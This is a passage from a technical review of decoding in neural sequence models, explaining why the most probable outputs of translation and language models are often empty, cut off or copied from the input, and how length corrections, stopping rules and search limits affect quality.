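When the large models had non-empty modes, these were often good answers. In random samples of ten, Yoshida judged nine of Alpaca's and eight of Guanaco's to be of high quality, though some of Guanaco's contained factual errors. The rest failed in ways that the translator had not:

- For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was a tag meaning "no output". The tag occurs in only 28 of its 52,000 training examples.
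- Guanaco's mode was sometimes a phrase copied from the instruction.
- LLaMA-7B often repeated all or part of the instruction, as it did in four of the ten sampled cases.

Yoshida and colleagues also ran the search on LLaMA-7B with the empty output blocked. For 17.2% of the instructions, the mode was then the string "\end{code}", which is markup from the typesetting language LaTeX. Another bad output had replaced the blocked one, much as happened when Stahlberg and Byrne set a minimum length. Yoshida and colleagues argue that a small amount of such material in the training data can cause this, even in a model with no errors.

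Yoshida and colleagues write that empty outputs appear to be the only problem with the translation model's modes (its most probable translations), but one of their own examples seems to be a small exception. They printed the modes for ten randomly chosen short sentences. One of the sentences says that a date should be 2014 and not 2013, and its mode was "Rather than 2013.", which leaves out the correct date.

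### Good translations at a fixed length

Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens. One example is a Chinese headline that the human translator translated as "Thailand Bomb Blasts At Tourist Hotspots Kill Four". The lengths in the table include the end token.

| Length | Most probable translation | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | about 1 in 2,700 |
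| 4 | "Four people died" | about 1 in 10,100 |
| 6 | "Four people were killed." | about 1 in 17,500 |
| 8 | "In Thailand, four people died." | about 1 in 31,900 |
| 10 | "A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people." | about 1 in 41,400 |
| 12 | "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." | about 1 in 14,800 |

Each longer version adds information, and the 12-token version is a good translation. It is also more probable than the best translations of 6, 8 and 10 tokens. Only the incomplete "Four people died" and the empty output are more probable, the latter by a factor of about five. Adding a token to a text always lowers its probability, but a longer translation can still be more probable than a shorter one if it doesn't begin with the same text.

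The story model gave similar results. In one story, a girl who loves the night sky gets a telescope from her father. The most probable ending was empty, but the most probable seven-token ending was "Sarah loved her new telescope", exactly what the human author had written. In a random sample of ten stories, all 30 fixed-length endings were grammatical and fitted their stories.

The translation model's results were more mixed. Yoshida and colleagues printed fixed-length modes for ten randomly chosen sentences that had empty modes and references of 25 to 35 tokens. At length 12, eight of the ten were grammatical and the other two broke off mid-sentence. At length 10, the mode for a sentence about the company Tata Steel was "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", a diplomatic title with no connection to the source. Full translations of these sentences don't fit into 10 or 12 tokens, so some failures were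 inevitable, but the Tata Steel example shows that fixing the length does not remove every bad mode.

The automatic scores were also modest. On sentences with references of up to 20 tokens, BLEU rose from 0.5 for the unrestricted modes to 5.8 for modes of length 12. BLEURT, a neural metric meant to capture meaning, rose from 27.7 to 47.9. The modes improved steadily as the allowed length grew, but many were still too short to translate the whole sentence.

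Exact search was too slow for anything longer, so Yoshida and colleagues tested realistic lengths with an approximate method. They trained a classifier to predict how many more tokens a partial translation would need, and used its predictions to guide a beam search toward a target length. They compared this with an ordinary beam search that blocked the end token until the target length and then forced it. With a beam width of 5 and the reference's length as the target, the guided search found the more probable translation for 62.5% of the sentences and the ordinary search for 26.4%. The guided search scored higher on BLEURT (63.9 against 59.9) and about the same on BLEU (17.3 against 17.4). The ordinary search often cut sentences off before they were finished, which BLEU hardly penalizes. When both methods aimed for the same length, finding more probable translations did no harm here.

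### Models since 2023

No study appears to have run exact search on a model newer than the LLaMA-7B family, so it is unknown how often the most likely output of a current language model is empty or otherwise useless.

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) is the most closely related recent work, though it studies likelihood without finding the mode. Zenn and Geiping tested models from the Qwen and Olmo families on mathematics, programming and other benchmarks. Within one benchmark, answers that a model gave a high probability were usually more likely to be correct. But when they changed the decoding method or its settings to obtain more probable answers, accuracy did not reliably improve. Among several answers to the same question, the more probable ones were not consistently the correct ones.

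They approximated the mode with beam search, using widths of 1 to 3 and a length correction, and by taking the most probable of 8, 16 or 32 sampled answers. Neither method would be likely to find an empty mode. If a model gave the empty output a probability of 1 in 9,000, as LLaMA-7B did on average, 32 samples would include it less than 0.4% of the time.

Exact search may also be harder to run on newer models, and not only because they are larger. The search discards any partial output that is less probable than the best complete output found so far, so it finishes quickly when some complete output has a fairly high probability. In older models, that was often the empty output. If further training makes empty outputs and other stock replies extremely improbable, this threshold will be much lower for any question with many possible long answers, and the search will have to keep far more partial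 outputs. It could then become impractical even if the most probable output was still a bad answer.

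## Why short outputs score highest, and what length corrections fix

Length bias is the tendency of short outputs to get a higher likelihood than correct longer ones. Every added token lowers the score, so a good long translation can be less probable than an empty output, even when the empty output's own probability is very low.

### The break-even length

In an example from Murray and Chiang, the correct translation is "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing". Their model gave the empty output a log-probability of −10.1, which is a probability of about 1 in 24,000. If a model gives every token of a correct translation a probability of 0.7, each token adds −0.357 to the score. After 28 tokens the translation scores −9.99, slightly above the empty output's −10.1. The 29th token lowers the score to −10.34, so the empty output scores higher.

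The break-even point depends heavily on how sure the model is of each token:

| Probability of each correct token | Length at which the empty output wins |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 tokens |
| 0.6 | 20 tokens |
| 0.7 | 29 tokens |
| 0.8 | 46 tokens |
| 0.9 | 96 tokens |

A per-token probability near 0.7 is realistic. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, measured an average log-probability of −0.40 per reference token in a German–English system, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67. Even a good model can have a figure this low, because it has to divide its probability between equally good choices, such as "But" and "However" at the start of a sentence.

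The model gives the empty output too much probability, since human translators almost never leave a sentence untranslated. To rank the empty output below a 60-token translation in which each token has probability 0.7, the model would have to give it a probability below 1 in 2 billion. Murray and Chiang compare this to setting a budget, because the model has to estimate how improbable the whole translation will be before producing the first word.

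In their example, the correct translation already scored lower than the empty output by the third step. Beam search still returns a translation at any width below 622, because the end token ranked 622nd among the possible first tokens.

Ending partway through a sentence can also score higher than finishing it, which produces a cut-off translation. Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021), in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, cut human reference translations off at every earlier position and counted how often the cut-off version scored higher than the full one. This happens whenever the end token is more probable at that point than the entire rest of the sentence. The rate ranged from 34% to 56% across their systems. A few of the cut-off versions may have been acceptable sentences, but most would have stopped midway.

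### Label bias

Murray and Chiang attribute the problem to label bias, a flaw that researchers first described in models that process text word by word without access to later words. They illustrate it with a toy system that translates "un hélicoptère" into English. The system writes its first word after reading only "un", which doesn't determine whether "a" or "an" will be right, so it gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. Then it reads "hélicoptère". After "a", three words are possible, "helicopter" (0.6), "chopper" (0.3) and "whirlybird" (0.1). After "an", the only possible word is "autogyro", with probability 1.

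The probability of "a helicopter" is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and that of "an autogyro" is 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so the odd translation scores higher. The system gave "an" too much probability at the first step and could not correct this at the second, because the probabilities of the possible second words must add up to 1 whatever the first word was. Greedy search avoids the mistake by choosing "a" and then "helicopter".

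An early end token works like "an" in this example. Nothing follows it, so the output's probability stops falling. If the model has overestimated the end token's probability, no later step can correct the error.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, object that this is not label bias in the strict sense. Strict label bias limits the distributions a model can represent, and it occurs only when part of the input is hidden. A translation model normally has the whole source sentence at every step. If the toy system had had access to "hélicoptère" from the start, it could have given "an" a very low probability. Sountsov and Sarawagi had made the same point in 2016. Eikema and Aziz accept that predicting one token at a time might affect what a model learns in training, but treat that as a separate matter.

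Murray and Chiang had already acknowledged that a translation model has access to the whole source. They argue that it can still assign the wrong probability to a partial output, and that later steps cannot correct this. The disagreement is thus mostly about the name, but it matters in practice. If the model were unable to represent the right distribution, no amount of training data would help, whereas estimation errors should shrink as training improves.

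To check their prediction that wider beams hurt weaker models more, Murray and Chiang retrained their Russian–English system on parts of its data. When the beam widened from 10 to 150, BLEU without length correction fell by 2.4 points with all the data, 3.6 with half of it and 1.9 with a tenth. These figures show no clear trend, so they provide little support for the prediction.

### Why training leaves the empty output too probable

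Shi and colleagues removed every sentence pair with an empty side from their English–German training data, but their models still gave empty translations a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Researchers have proposed several reasons why training doesn't lower this probability further.

Sountsov and Sarawagi point to the training loss, which compares only next tokens. Suppose that the correct first word has a probability of 0.5 and the end token 0.0001. The correct word leads by 8.5 in log-probability, and moving all of the end token's probability to it would improve the loss by only 0.0002, so training does little to lower that probability further. But if 30 more tokens follow at 0.7 each, they reduce the full translation's log-probability by 10.7. The full translation ends up 2.2 below the empty output, which is therefore about nine times as probable. Regularization, which discourages extreme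 parameter values to keep the model from memorizing its training data, also discourages a much smaller end-token probability.

They checked this by examining their chat systems' wrong predictions. In 27% of those on Reddit and 21% on subtitles, the true reply had the more probable token where it diverged from the predicted reply, but a lower probability overall. For long Reddit replies, the share rose to about half. They also built a model that scores whole replies at once. It did better on long replies, but it can only choose from a fixed list, so it cannot write a new translation.

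Shi and colleagues attribute the bias toward short outputs to the end token. The same token closes every training sentence, whether it has five words or fifty, and the network represents it by the same set of numbers at every position. The model has to make this token very likely where a sentence ends and very unlikely everywhere else. They argue that, as a result, it gives the token some probability at positions where no sentence ever ended.

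To test this, Shi and colleagues gave sentences of each length their own end token. In a German–English test with 200 sentences and a beam width of 512, the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, and the average log-probability of an empty output fell from −9.41 to −30.7. The end token for length zero never occurred in training, so the model unsurprisingly learned to avoid it. Outputs were still too short, but their length rose from 0.26 to 0.74 times that of the references. The researchers did not report whether the translations had improved.

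In another experiment, they reduced uncertainty about length by removing English–German training pairs in which the translation had an unusual length for its source. Keeping the most common 75% of lengths cut empty outputs from 42.5% to 20%, and keeping the most common 50% cut them to 1%. The filter probably also removed many badly matched pairs, so the drop may not be due to length alone.

They offer the same explanation for why their Chinese–Japanese systems produced almost no empty outputs. Sentence length may matter just as much. By their averages, the empty output would start to outscore a reference translation at about 21 tokens for Japanese–Chinese and 22 for German–English. Because these lengths are so close, a test set with shorter sentences would produce far fewer empty outputs, and the Japanese–Chinese set included everyday expressions and dialogue.

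### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is a common training technique that makes a model less confident. Instead of training the model to give the correct token a probability of 1, engineers typically set a target of about 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary. If q is the true probability of a token, α the amount of smoothing and V the vocabulary size, a perfectly trained model gives that token a probability of

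(1 − α) q + α / V

*The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022) shows that label smoothing penalizes every token. With α = 0.1, it lowers each token's log-probability by 0.105, so a 30-token translation becomes about 24 times less probable. It also sets a minimum probability for the empty output. With a vocabulary of 32,000, that minimum is 1 in 320,000, while a translation of 121 tokens can have a probability of at most 0.9¹²¹, which is lower. A model that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would therefore give an empty output a higher probability than any translation of 121 tokens or more, whatever the source.

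Shi and colleagues give a more typical example, a German sentence with a 20-word English translation. Without smoothing, the translation scores about −8.0 and the empty output −8.94. With smoothing, the translation scores −10.2 and the empty output −9.41, so the empty output ranks higher. Smoothing made both less probable, but it lowered the translation's score more.

But smoothing is only part of the cause. In the same German–English system, 52.5% of outputs were empty with smoothing and 43.0% without it. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (Peters and Martins, 2021) also reports that smoothing usually makes the empty string outscore the beam search output more often. Models that can give unsuitable tokens zero probability had this problem much less often.

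Liang and colleagues measured the effect on translation quality. Each cell in the table gives BLEU at beam width 4 and then at width 200, both without length correction.

| Translation from English into | No smoothing | Smoothing | Smoothing, adjusted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 24.2 → 23.4 | 24.5 → 23.4 | 24.3 → 24.1 |
| German | 40.3 → 38.2 | 40.0 → 37.2 | 40.2 → 39.3 |
| French | 38.9 → 35.5 | 39.1 → 35.6 | 39.2 → 36.6 |
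| Chinese | 28.6 → 24.8 | 29.5 → 23.7 | 29.4 → 26.5 |

Models trained with smoothing lost 3.3 points on average and those trained without it lost 2.5, so dropping smoothing would have avoided about a quarter of the loss.

For the last column, the program subtracted a small amount from every token's probability, set negative results to zero and rescaled the rest. Subtracting α/V would undo the smoothing, but the results in the table come from subtracting 1,000 times as much, about 0.3 percentage points. That eliminates every token with a probability below that, which would usually include an end token at the start of a sentence. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how much of the problem smoothing had caused.

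### Training against early endings

Kulikov and colleagues tried to remove the bias directly by training existing models further with an added penalty wherever a cut-off reference translation came too close to outscoring the full one. The rate of such cases fell from 34% to as little as 3% in their best system and from 56% to 17% in their worst, while the models predicted the references about as well as before. Two models can therefore be about equally good at next-token prediction but differ greatly in length bias, which fits Sountsov and Sarawagi's account of the training loss.

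With a strong enough penalty, output length hardly changed as the beam widened. BLEU still fell at large widths, though by less than without the penalty, and it did not improve at ordinary widths. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (Kumar and Sarawagi, 2019) traces the problem largely to unreliable probabilities for the end token. Adjusting the model's probabilities likewise reduced but did not eliminate the loss of quality from wider beams.

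Short outputs can score highest even when a model gives most of its probability to translations of normal length. Eikema and Aziz drew random samples from translation models and found that they were about as long as human translations, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (Riley and Chiang, 2022) likewise found length bias in the most probable output but generally not in random samples. The bias was stronger in tasks where the input left more freedom in what to write. This agrees with the break-even calculation, because more freedom means a lower probability for each token.

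### Correcting the score

Statistical translation systems also favored short outputs, so their designers added a bonus for each word. The search had to cover the whole source sentence before it could stop, a safeguard that neural systems lack because they can stop whenever they produce the end token.

Most repairs leave the neural model alone and change the score used to rank its outputs. Murray and Chiang list three common ones. With s for an output's log-likelihood and m for its length, they are:

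- **Length normalization:** s / m
- **Google's penalty:** s / [(5 + m)^α / (5 + 1)^α]
- **Word reward:** s + γm

Engineers choose the values of α and γ, and this α is unrelated to label smoothing. The table applies each formula to the earlier example, with an empty output scoring −10.1 and translations whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7. Lengths include the end token.

| Score | Empty output | 30 tokens | 60 tokens |
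|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −10.1 | −10.7 | −21.4 |
| Length normalization | −10.1 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Google's penalty, α = 0.2 | −10.1 | −7.5 | −13.3 |
| Google's penalty, α = 0.6 | −10.1 | −3.7 | −5.1 |
| Word reward, γ = 0.5 | −9.6 | 4.3 | 8.6 |

A weak version of Google's penalty lets the 30-token translation outscore a shorter output, but not the 60-token one. A word reward that is too large has the opposite effect and encourages padding. A reward of 0.5 is more than a typical token subtracts from the score here, so the score keeps rising as the output grows.

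*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) combines the length penalty with a coverage penalty. The network's attention weights indicate how much it used each source word while writing the translation, and the score drops for every source word whose weights add up to less than 1. This restores some of the protection that statistical systems had. On English–French development data, plain likelihood scored 30.3 BLEU, the best length penalty alone scored 31.2, and both penalties together scored 31.4. Setting the strength of both penalties to 1 lowered the score to 27.2, which is worse than using no correction.

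The corrections mattered less once Google had trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded whole translations for matching the reference. They then raised BLEU only from 32.0 to 32.2. (The system usually kept 8 to 12 partial outputs. Yang and colleagues give its beam width as 3, but in Google's paper that number is a cutoff for discarding low-scoring candidates.)

Murray and Chiang set the word reward, γ, automatically. Their program translates about 1,000 sentences, raises γ if the outputs are shorter than the references, lowers it if they are longer, and repeats until the value settles. This took between 7 minutes and 18 hours, depending on the model and the beam width. A reward that suits one system may be quite wrong for another. At width 10, γ settled at 1.20 for French–English and 0.35 for English–French, although the two systems had the same design and training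 data.

Huang, Zhao and Ma (2018), in *When to Finish?*, avoid padding by paying the reward only up to an expected length, which they set at 1.27 times the source length for Chinese–English. Yang and colleagues replaced this fixed ratio with a small network that predicts the right length for each sentence, and proposed two scores that need no tuned reward:

- The adaptive reward pays, at each step up to the predicted length, the average cost of the tokens in the beam. A token of typical probability then costs nothing.
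- BP-Norm adds the logarithm of BLEU's brevity penalty to the length-normalized score, using the predicted length in place of the reference's.

### When to stop searching

When outputs are scored by plain likelihood, a program can stop searching once a finished output scores at least as high as every unfinished one. Huang and colleagues proved that this rule returns the best finished output available at a given beam width. It produced more probable outputs than the rule in OpenNMT, a widely used translation program, and at width 10 it stopped three to five steps sooner. But without a length correction, its translations got worse beyond width 4 because they became extremely short.

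Length corrections make this rule unsafe, because a corrected score can rise as an output grows. Suppose a finished output has five tokens and an average log-probability of −0.5, while an unfinished one of the same length has a total of −3.0 and an average of −0.6. If the unfinished output gains five more tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, its average improves to −0.41 and beats the finished output's, but a program that stopped as soon as the finished output led would never find it.

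Yang and colleagues therefore compute the best average that an unfinished output could still reach. If all its remaining tokens were certain, its total would stay at −3.0, and with a maximum length of 12 its average could rise to −0.25. That is higher than −0.5, so the search continues. Their experiments used the predicted length as the maximum, so the guarantee doesn't cover outputs longer than predicted. At widths of about 40, this rule alone raised the test score of length normalization from 34.3 to 35.1 BLEU.

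The popular libraries Hugging Face Transformers and fairseq use another stopping rule. As Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, these libraries set finished outputs aside and stop as soon as they have k of them, where k is the beam width. The textbook algorithm tends to search for longer because it leaves finished outputs in the beam, where better candidates can still push them out, and continues until all k places hold finished outputs.

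Kasai and colleagues added a setting to the library version that controls how many finished outputs it collects before stopping. They set it to twice the beam width for translation and half the beam width for summarization, with beam widths of 4 to 6 and a length correction. CNN/DailyMail, like XSum, is a collection of news articles with summaries.

| Search | English–German (COMET) | CNN/DailyMail (ROUGE-L) | XSum (ROUGE-L) |
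|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.7 | 30.7 | 34.3 |
| Textbook beam search | 48.2 | 28.0 | 33.1 |
| Library beam search | 47.9 | 30.3 | 34.4 |
| Library, adjusted stopping | 48.3 | 31.2 | 35.4 |

Running the search longer improved translation slightly but made summarization worse. On both summarization sets, the textbook algorithm did worse than greedy search. The stopping rule also complicates experiments on beam width, because in these libraries, raising the width from 5 to 50 makes the program both keep more partial outputs and wait for 50 finished ones before stopping.

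A narrow beam can also cause early endings. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a translation model for Masewalkopa, a variety of the Mexican language Nawatl, that sometimes stopped mid-word on short inputs. Widening the beam from 4 to 8 fixed this in the developers' regression tests, because the complete word stayed in the beam long enough to outscore the fragment. The developers attribute the problem to a combination of the model's scores, the way it splits words, length normalization and the stopping rule.

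### What the corrections recover

A tuned word reward almost completely restored the Russian–English system whose output collapsed at width 1000. Murray and Chiang used it to raise the system's score at that width from 3.7 to 25.7 BLEU. The table shows the results for this system and their others at the narrowest and widest beams they tried.

| System | Beam width | Uncorrected | Length normalization | Tuned word reward |
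|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian–English | 10 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 26.5 |
| Russian–English | 1000 | 3.7 | 25.3 | 25.7 |
| German–English | 10 | 29.6 | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| German–English | 75 | 28.2 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| French–English | 10 | 30.0 | 30.7 | 29.4 |
| French–English | 200 | 19.4 | 30.7 | 29.8 |
| English–French | 10 | 25.8 | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| English–French | 200 | 24.3 | 25.5 | 25.5 |

The Russian–English METEOR score at width 1000 also rose, from 12.8 to 31.2, so the recovery does not depend on BLEU's brevity penalty. The corrected systems' scores hardly changed between widths 10 and 200, so wider beams no longer did harm but brought little benefit.

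Yang and colleagues saw small gains from wider beams with length corrections. On their Chinese–English test set, uncorrected search at width 5 scored 32.9. With BP-Norm, the score rose from 35.8 at widths of about 15 to 36.2 at about 40. The adaptive reward did equally well, but plain length normalization reached only 34.3 at the larger widths.

BLEU may exaggerate the advantage of BP-Norm, which has the same form as BLEU. The length-normalized outputs were 0.88 times as long as the references, and the BP-Norm outputs were 0.99 times as long. Without BLEU's brevity penalty, the length-normalized outputs would have scored roughly 39 and the BP-Norm outputs roughly 37, so BP-Norm's entire gain came from length. BLEU does not measure how well the added words conveyed what the shorter translations had left out.

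Length correction matters less where the input nearly determines the output. *LLMs and Speech* (2026) tests speech recognition with a small language model, Qwen2 0.5B. Without length normalization, its word error rate on the test set was 6.34% at beam width 4 and 6.51% at width 32. With normalization, the rates rose slightly to 6.64% and 6.86%, but on the development set normalization lowered the error rate slightly. A transcript allows much less choice of wording than a translation, so this result fits Riley and Chiang's finding about constrained tasks, but it doesn't show that language models translate without length bias.

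### What the corrections leave unsolved

Length corrections can reduce accuracy when the correct output is short. In Sountsov and Sarawagi's chat experiments, length normalization favored longer replies but made the systems less accurate when the true reply was short. Murray and Chiang also saw slightly lower scores on their shortest sentences. Even with correction, the Russian–English system scored about one BLEU point lower at beam width 1000 than at its best width.

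Stahlberg and Byrne object that length normalization and word rewards are heuristics with no justification in probability theory, and that they often work only at one beam width unless engineers retune them. Murray and Chiang's results support the second point for the word reward, whose best value changed with the width. But length normalization has nothing to tune, and in their experiments it worked about equally well from width 10 to width 200.

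A stricter test is to combine length normalization with exact search, which makes no search errors. The ordinary exact method doesn't work here because it relies on scores that only fall as the output gets longer. Stahlberg and Byrne instead set a separate bound for each possible length, up to a limit such as 1.2 times the source length. Each bound was the total log-probability an output of that length would need to match the average of the translation found by beam search. The program found the most probable output of each length, then chose the one with the best average. The results cover the same 48.3% of the test set as their fixed-length searches.

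| Search | BLEU, plain likelihood | BLEU, length normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam, width 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 |

Stahlberg and Byrne emphasize that exact search with length normalization scores 36.4, below plain beam search's 37.0. They conclude that normalization produces roughly the right length without fixing the model. But normalization also lowered beam search at width 10 to 36.3, so the shortfall comes from the normalized score, not from searching harder. With that score, exact search did as well as beam search, and the curse disappeared on these sentences. As with the fixed-length searches, the evidence is weaker for long sentences.

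Length is probably not the whole explanation, since in Kulikov and colleagues' experiment, BLEU fell even when output length held steady. A length correction cannot remove a bad output that is as long as a good one, such as a copy of the source sentence.

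## How copied text and other rare outputs become the most probable

In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Auli and colleagues traced much of the damage from wide beams to copies of the source sentence. The damage occurred even though their systems already normalized for length by ranking outputs by log-probability per token.

### Copies of the source sentence

Ott and colleagues noticed the copies when they drew random translations from an English–French model and plotted each one's log-probability against its BLEU score. One cluster had extremely high probability but extremely low BLEU. These outputs repeated the source, an English sentence about a television series, almost word for word.

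The model had learned this from its training data. Developers add large amounts of text collected from the web, and automatic collection sometimes pairs a sentence with itself. Ott and colleagues counted a pair as a copy if the words shared by both sides made up at least half of all the different words in the pair, ignoring punctuation and numbers. By that measure, 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs in two standard training sets were copies.

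The English–French model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, matching the share of copies in the training data. After three copied tokens, it gave the rest of the copy a probability close to 1.

A rough calculation shows how this can make a bad output the most probable one. Suppose the first token of a copy has a probability of 0.01 and each of the next 19 has 0.99. The whole copy then has a probability of about 0.008. A correct translation of the same length, with a probability of 0.7 for each token, has a probability of about 0.0008. The copy is about ten times as probable as this translation, even though the model would start a copy in only one of every hundred samples on average.

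Like the empty output, the copy drops out of a narrow beam at the first step if enough other first words are more probable. A wider beam may keep it, and from then on its score hardly falls, while the scores of real translations drop with every token. In Ott and colleagues' English–French system, copies made up 2.6% of outputs with greedy search and 3.5% at width 20. Cohen (2021) describes Cohen and Beck's beam-width study more fully in *Empirical Models of Heuristic Search in AI Planning and Neural Sequence Decoding*. The study's English–German system produced 23 copies among 3,003 translations with greedy search, 179 at width 25 and 567 at width 250.

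Ott and colleagues tested whether copies in the training data cause the decline. They trained English–German models on about 270,000 sentence pairs from news commentary that contained no copies, then replaced a random share of the translations with their source sentences and trained again. Replacing 1% lowered BLEU at beam width 20 by 3.3 points. Replacing 10% more than halved the score at every beam width except 1, which is greedy search.

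With no copies added, BLEU rose as the beam widened. The clean set was less than a twentieth the size of the full training set, so in this comparison having clean data did more to prevent the curse than having more data.

The decline also appeared without beam search. Ott and colleagues drew up to 10,000 random translations of each sentence and kept the most probable one. As they drew more, the chosen translation became more probable, but its BLEU score eventually fell. Shorter translations explain little of the drop, because BLEU's brevity penalty moved only from 0.975 at 300 samples to 0.966 at 10,000.

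They tried two repairs:

- **Filtering the training data.** A model trained on the clean news commentary scored every pair in the full set, and the researchers removed the pairs with low scores. This left about 4 million of the 5.9 million pairs.
- **Blocking copies during the search.** The program discarded any finished output that overlapped with the source by half or more.

Each repair greatly reduced the loss at wide beams. Using both gave the best result, 0.5 BLEU above the original model. But Cohen points out that with copies blocked, BLEU still fell by about a point at width 200, so copies cannot be the only bad outputs that a wide beam finds.

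### Improbable beginnings

Cohen and Beck argue that copies belong to a larger class of outputs, which begin with an improbable token and continue with very probable ones. They call any step where an output departs from the most probable next token a search discrepancy. The discrepancy gap measures the size of the departure:

gap = log P(most probable next token) − log P(chosen token)

In Cohen and Beck's example, a system is translating "How are you?" into French and has written "comment". The most probable next word is "vas", with a log-probability of −0.69, so its gap is 0. The word "est" has a log-probability of −0.92 and a gap of 0.23. "Venu" has a log-probability of −2.99 and a gap of 2.30, so it is a tenth as probable as "vas".

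As the beam widened, discrepancies near the start of the output became more common and larger, while the number later in the sentence stayed about the same. At width 5, the first token was not the most probable one in 386 of the English–German translations. Of these, 200 scored better than the greedy translation and 169 scored worse. Widths of 100 and 250 produced many more early discrepancies, but almost all of the additional ones were in translations that scored worse than the greedy ones. The discrepancies in those translations were also much larger.

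Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because any output more probable than the greedy one must include a less probable token somewhere and make up the loss later. The sizes of the loss and the gain vary with the beam width. In the captioning system, going from greedy search to width 250 lowered the average total log-probability of the first two tokens by 0.6, from −1.48 to −2.08, and raised the total for all later tokens by about 3, from −6.98 to −4.01.

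Many of these very predictable endings came from the training data. At width 250, 576 of the 5,000 captions were identical to training captions, compared with 163 for greedy search. The headline system did something similar with the phrase "sports scoreboard". Its training set included 2,971 texts with headlines such as "Friday's sports scoreboard", and nearly all of those texts mentioned the same weekday as their headline. When a test article mentioned a weekday, the model gave that weekday a small probability as the first word of the headline, and the rest of the phrase was then very predictable. The system never wrote such a headline at width 3, but it wrote 17 at width 25 and 19 at width 100, all of them incorrect.

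At width 25, about 40% of the English–German translations that began with a discrepancy and scored worse than greedy search were copies. Cohen also tested an English–Chinese system that produced no copies, and its score still fell from 33.2 BLEU at width 3 to 29.6 at width 250.

Cohen concludes that length bias did not cause these losses, because the translation and summarization systems used length normalization and output length barely changed. That is convincing for English–German, where outputs at width 250 were 0.98 times as long as at the best width, but for English–French they were 0.91 times as long. If the English–French outputs at the best width matched the references in length, BLEU's brevity penalty alone would account for nearly 4 of the 5.8 points lost. Length bias may therefore have caused much of the English–French loss, even with normalization.

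### Keeping improbable tokens out of the beam

If large gaps lead to bad outputs, a search that excludes them should not get worse as the beam widens. Cohen and Beck tested two rules for excluding them. One allows only tokens whose gap is below a limit, and the other allows only the two or three most probable continuations of each partial output. They chose the limits using separate validation data. The table compares the best result of ordinary beam search with the results at width 250. The scores are ROUGE-1 for headlines and BLEU for everything else.

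| Task | Ordinary search, best width | Ordinary search, width 250 | Gap limit, width 250 | Rank limit, width 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 26.11 | 21.38 | 26.29 | 26.10 |
| English–French | 40.83 | 35.03 | 41.06 | 41.02 |
| English–Chinese | 33.17 | 29.61 | 33.50 | 33.30 |
| Headlines | 34.22 | 33.23 | 34.32 | 34.32 |
| Captions | 32.36 | 29.79 | 32.35 | 30.87 |

The gap limit removed almost all of the loss in quality in every task, and the rank limit did the same in every task except captioning. Either limit cut the number of copies among the English–German translations at beam width 250 from 567 to 55.

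For English–German, the largest gap allowed was 1.5, so a token had to be at least 22% as probable as the best one. For captions, the limit was 0.45, which required at least 64%. A rule this strict would also block nearly every empty output, because the end token is rarely close in probability to the best first word. It therefore helps prevent both copies and early endings without measuring length.

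But the experiment does not show that early discrepancies are the cause, since both rules apply at every position in the sentence. It also gives little reason to use a wide beam, because the English–German system gained only 0.18 BLEU from a beam 50 times as wide as the best ordinary one. The model still gives the bad outputs a high likelihood, and the rules only prevent the search from reaching them.

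### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

Ott and colleagues cautioned that even a model that matched the training data perfectly could have a copy as its most probable output. When a sentence has many good translations, each of them may be less common in the data than a copy.

Yoshida and colleagues turned this into a general argument. Suppose that people would write one of N good outputs for a given input, each equally often. In a share ε of the training examples, an error replaces the good output with one of M bad outputs, again each equally often. A perfectly trained model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one a probability of ε/M. The mode is bad when

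ε/M > (1 − ε)/N

Multiplying both sides by MN gives εN > (1 − ε)M, and moving the ε terms to one side gives

ε > M / (M + N)

The first example is a simple sentence with 20 good translations and 10 possible bad outputs. The most probable output stays good unless more than 10/(10 + 20), or a third, of the training examples are bad.

Their other example is the abstract of a scientific paper, for which they assume 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, as many as a writer could produce by making 100 independent choices between two wordings. With 10 bad outputs, the threshold is 10/2¹⁰⁰, or about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. Even if only one training example in a trillion is bad, each bad output has a probability of 10⁻¹³, while each good abstract has a probability of less than 10⁻³⁰. Sampling from this model would produce a bad abstract once in a trillion attempts on average, but exact search would return one every time.

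Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors. They are rare as a group, but the group has so few members that each one is more probable than any single good output. Empty strings and copies of the input are extreme cases, because there is only one of each for any input.

Sampling has the opposite weakness. In another example from the paper, a model learns from 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A typical sample contains ten errors, and only about 1 in 38,000 contains none. The paper gives the chance of no errors as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is actually the chance that every word is misspelled. The most probable story has no errors, since each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than in any particular wrong way.

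The argument relies on all good outputs being equally probable. But real translators have favorite wordings, and the mode stays good as long as one good translation is more probable than any bad one. This is more likely for short sentences than for long ones. The calculation shows that a model can have a bad mode without having made an error. It cannot show whether a particular bad mode comes from noise in the data or from a mistake by the model, and Yoshida and colleagues say that current models do not fit their data perfectly.

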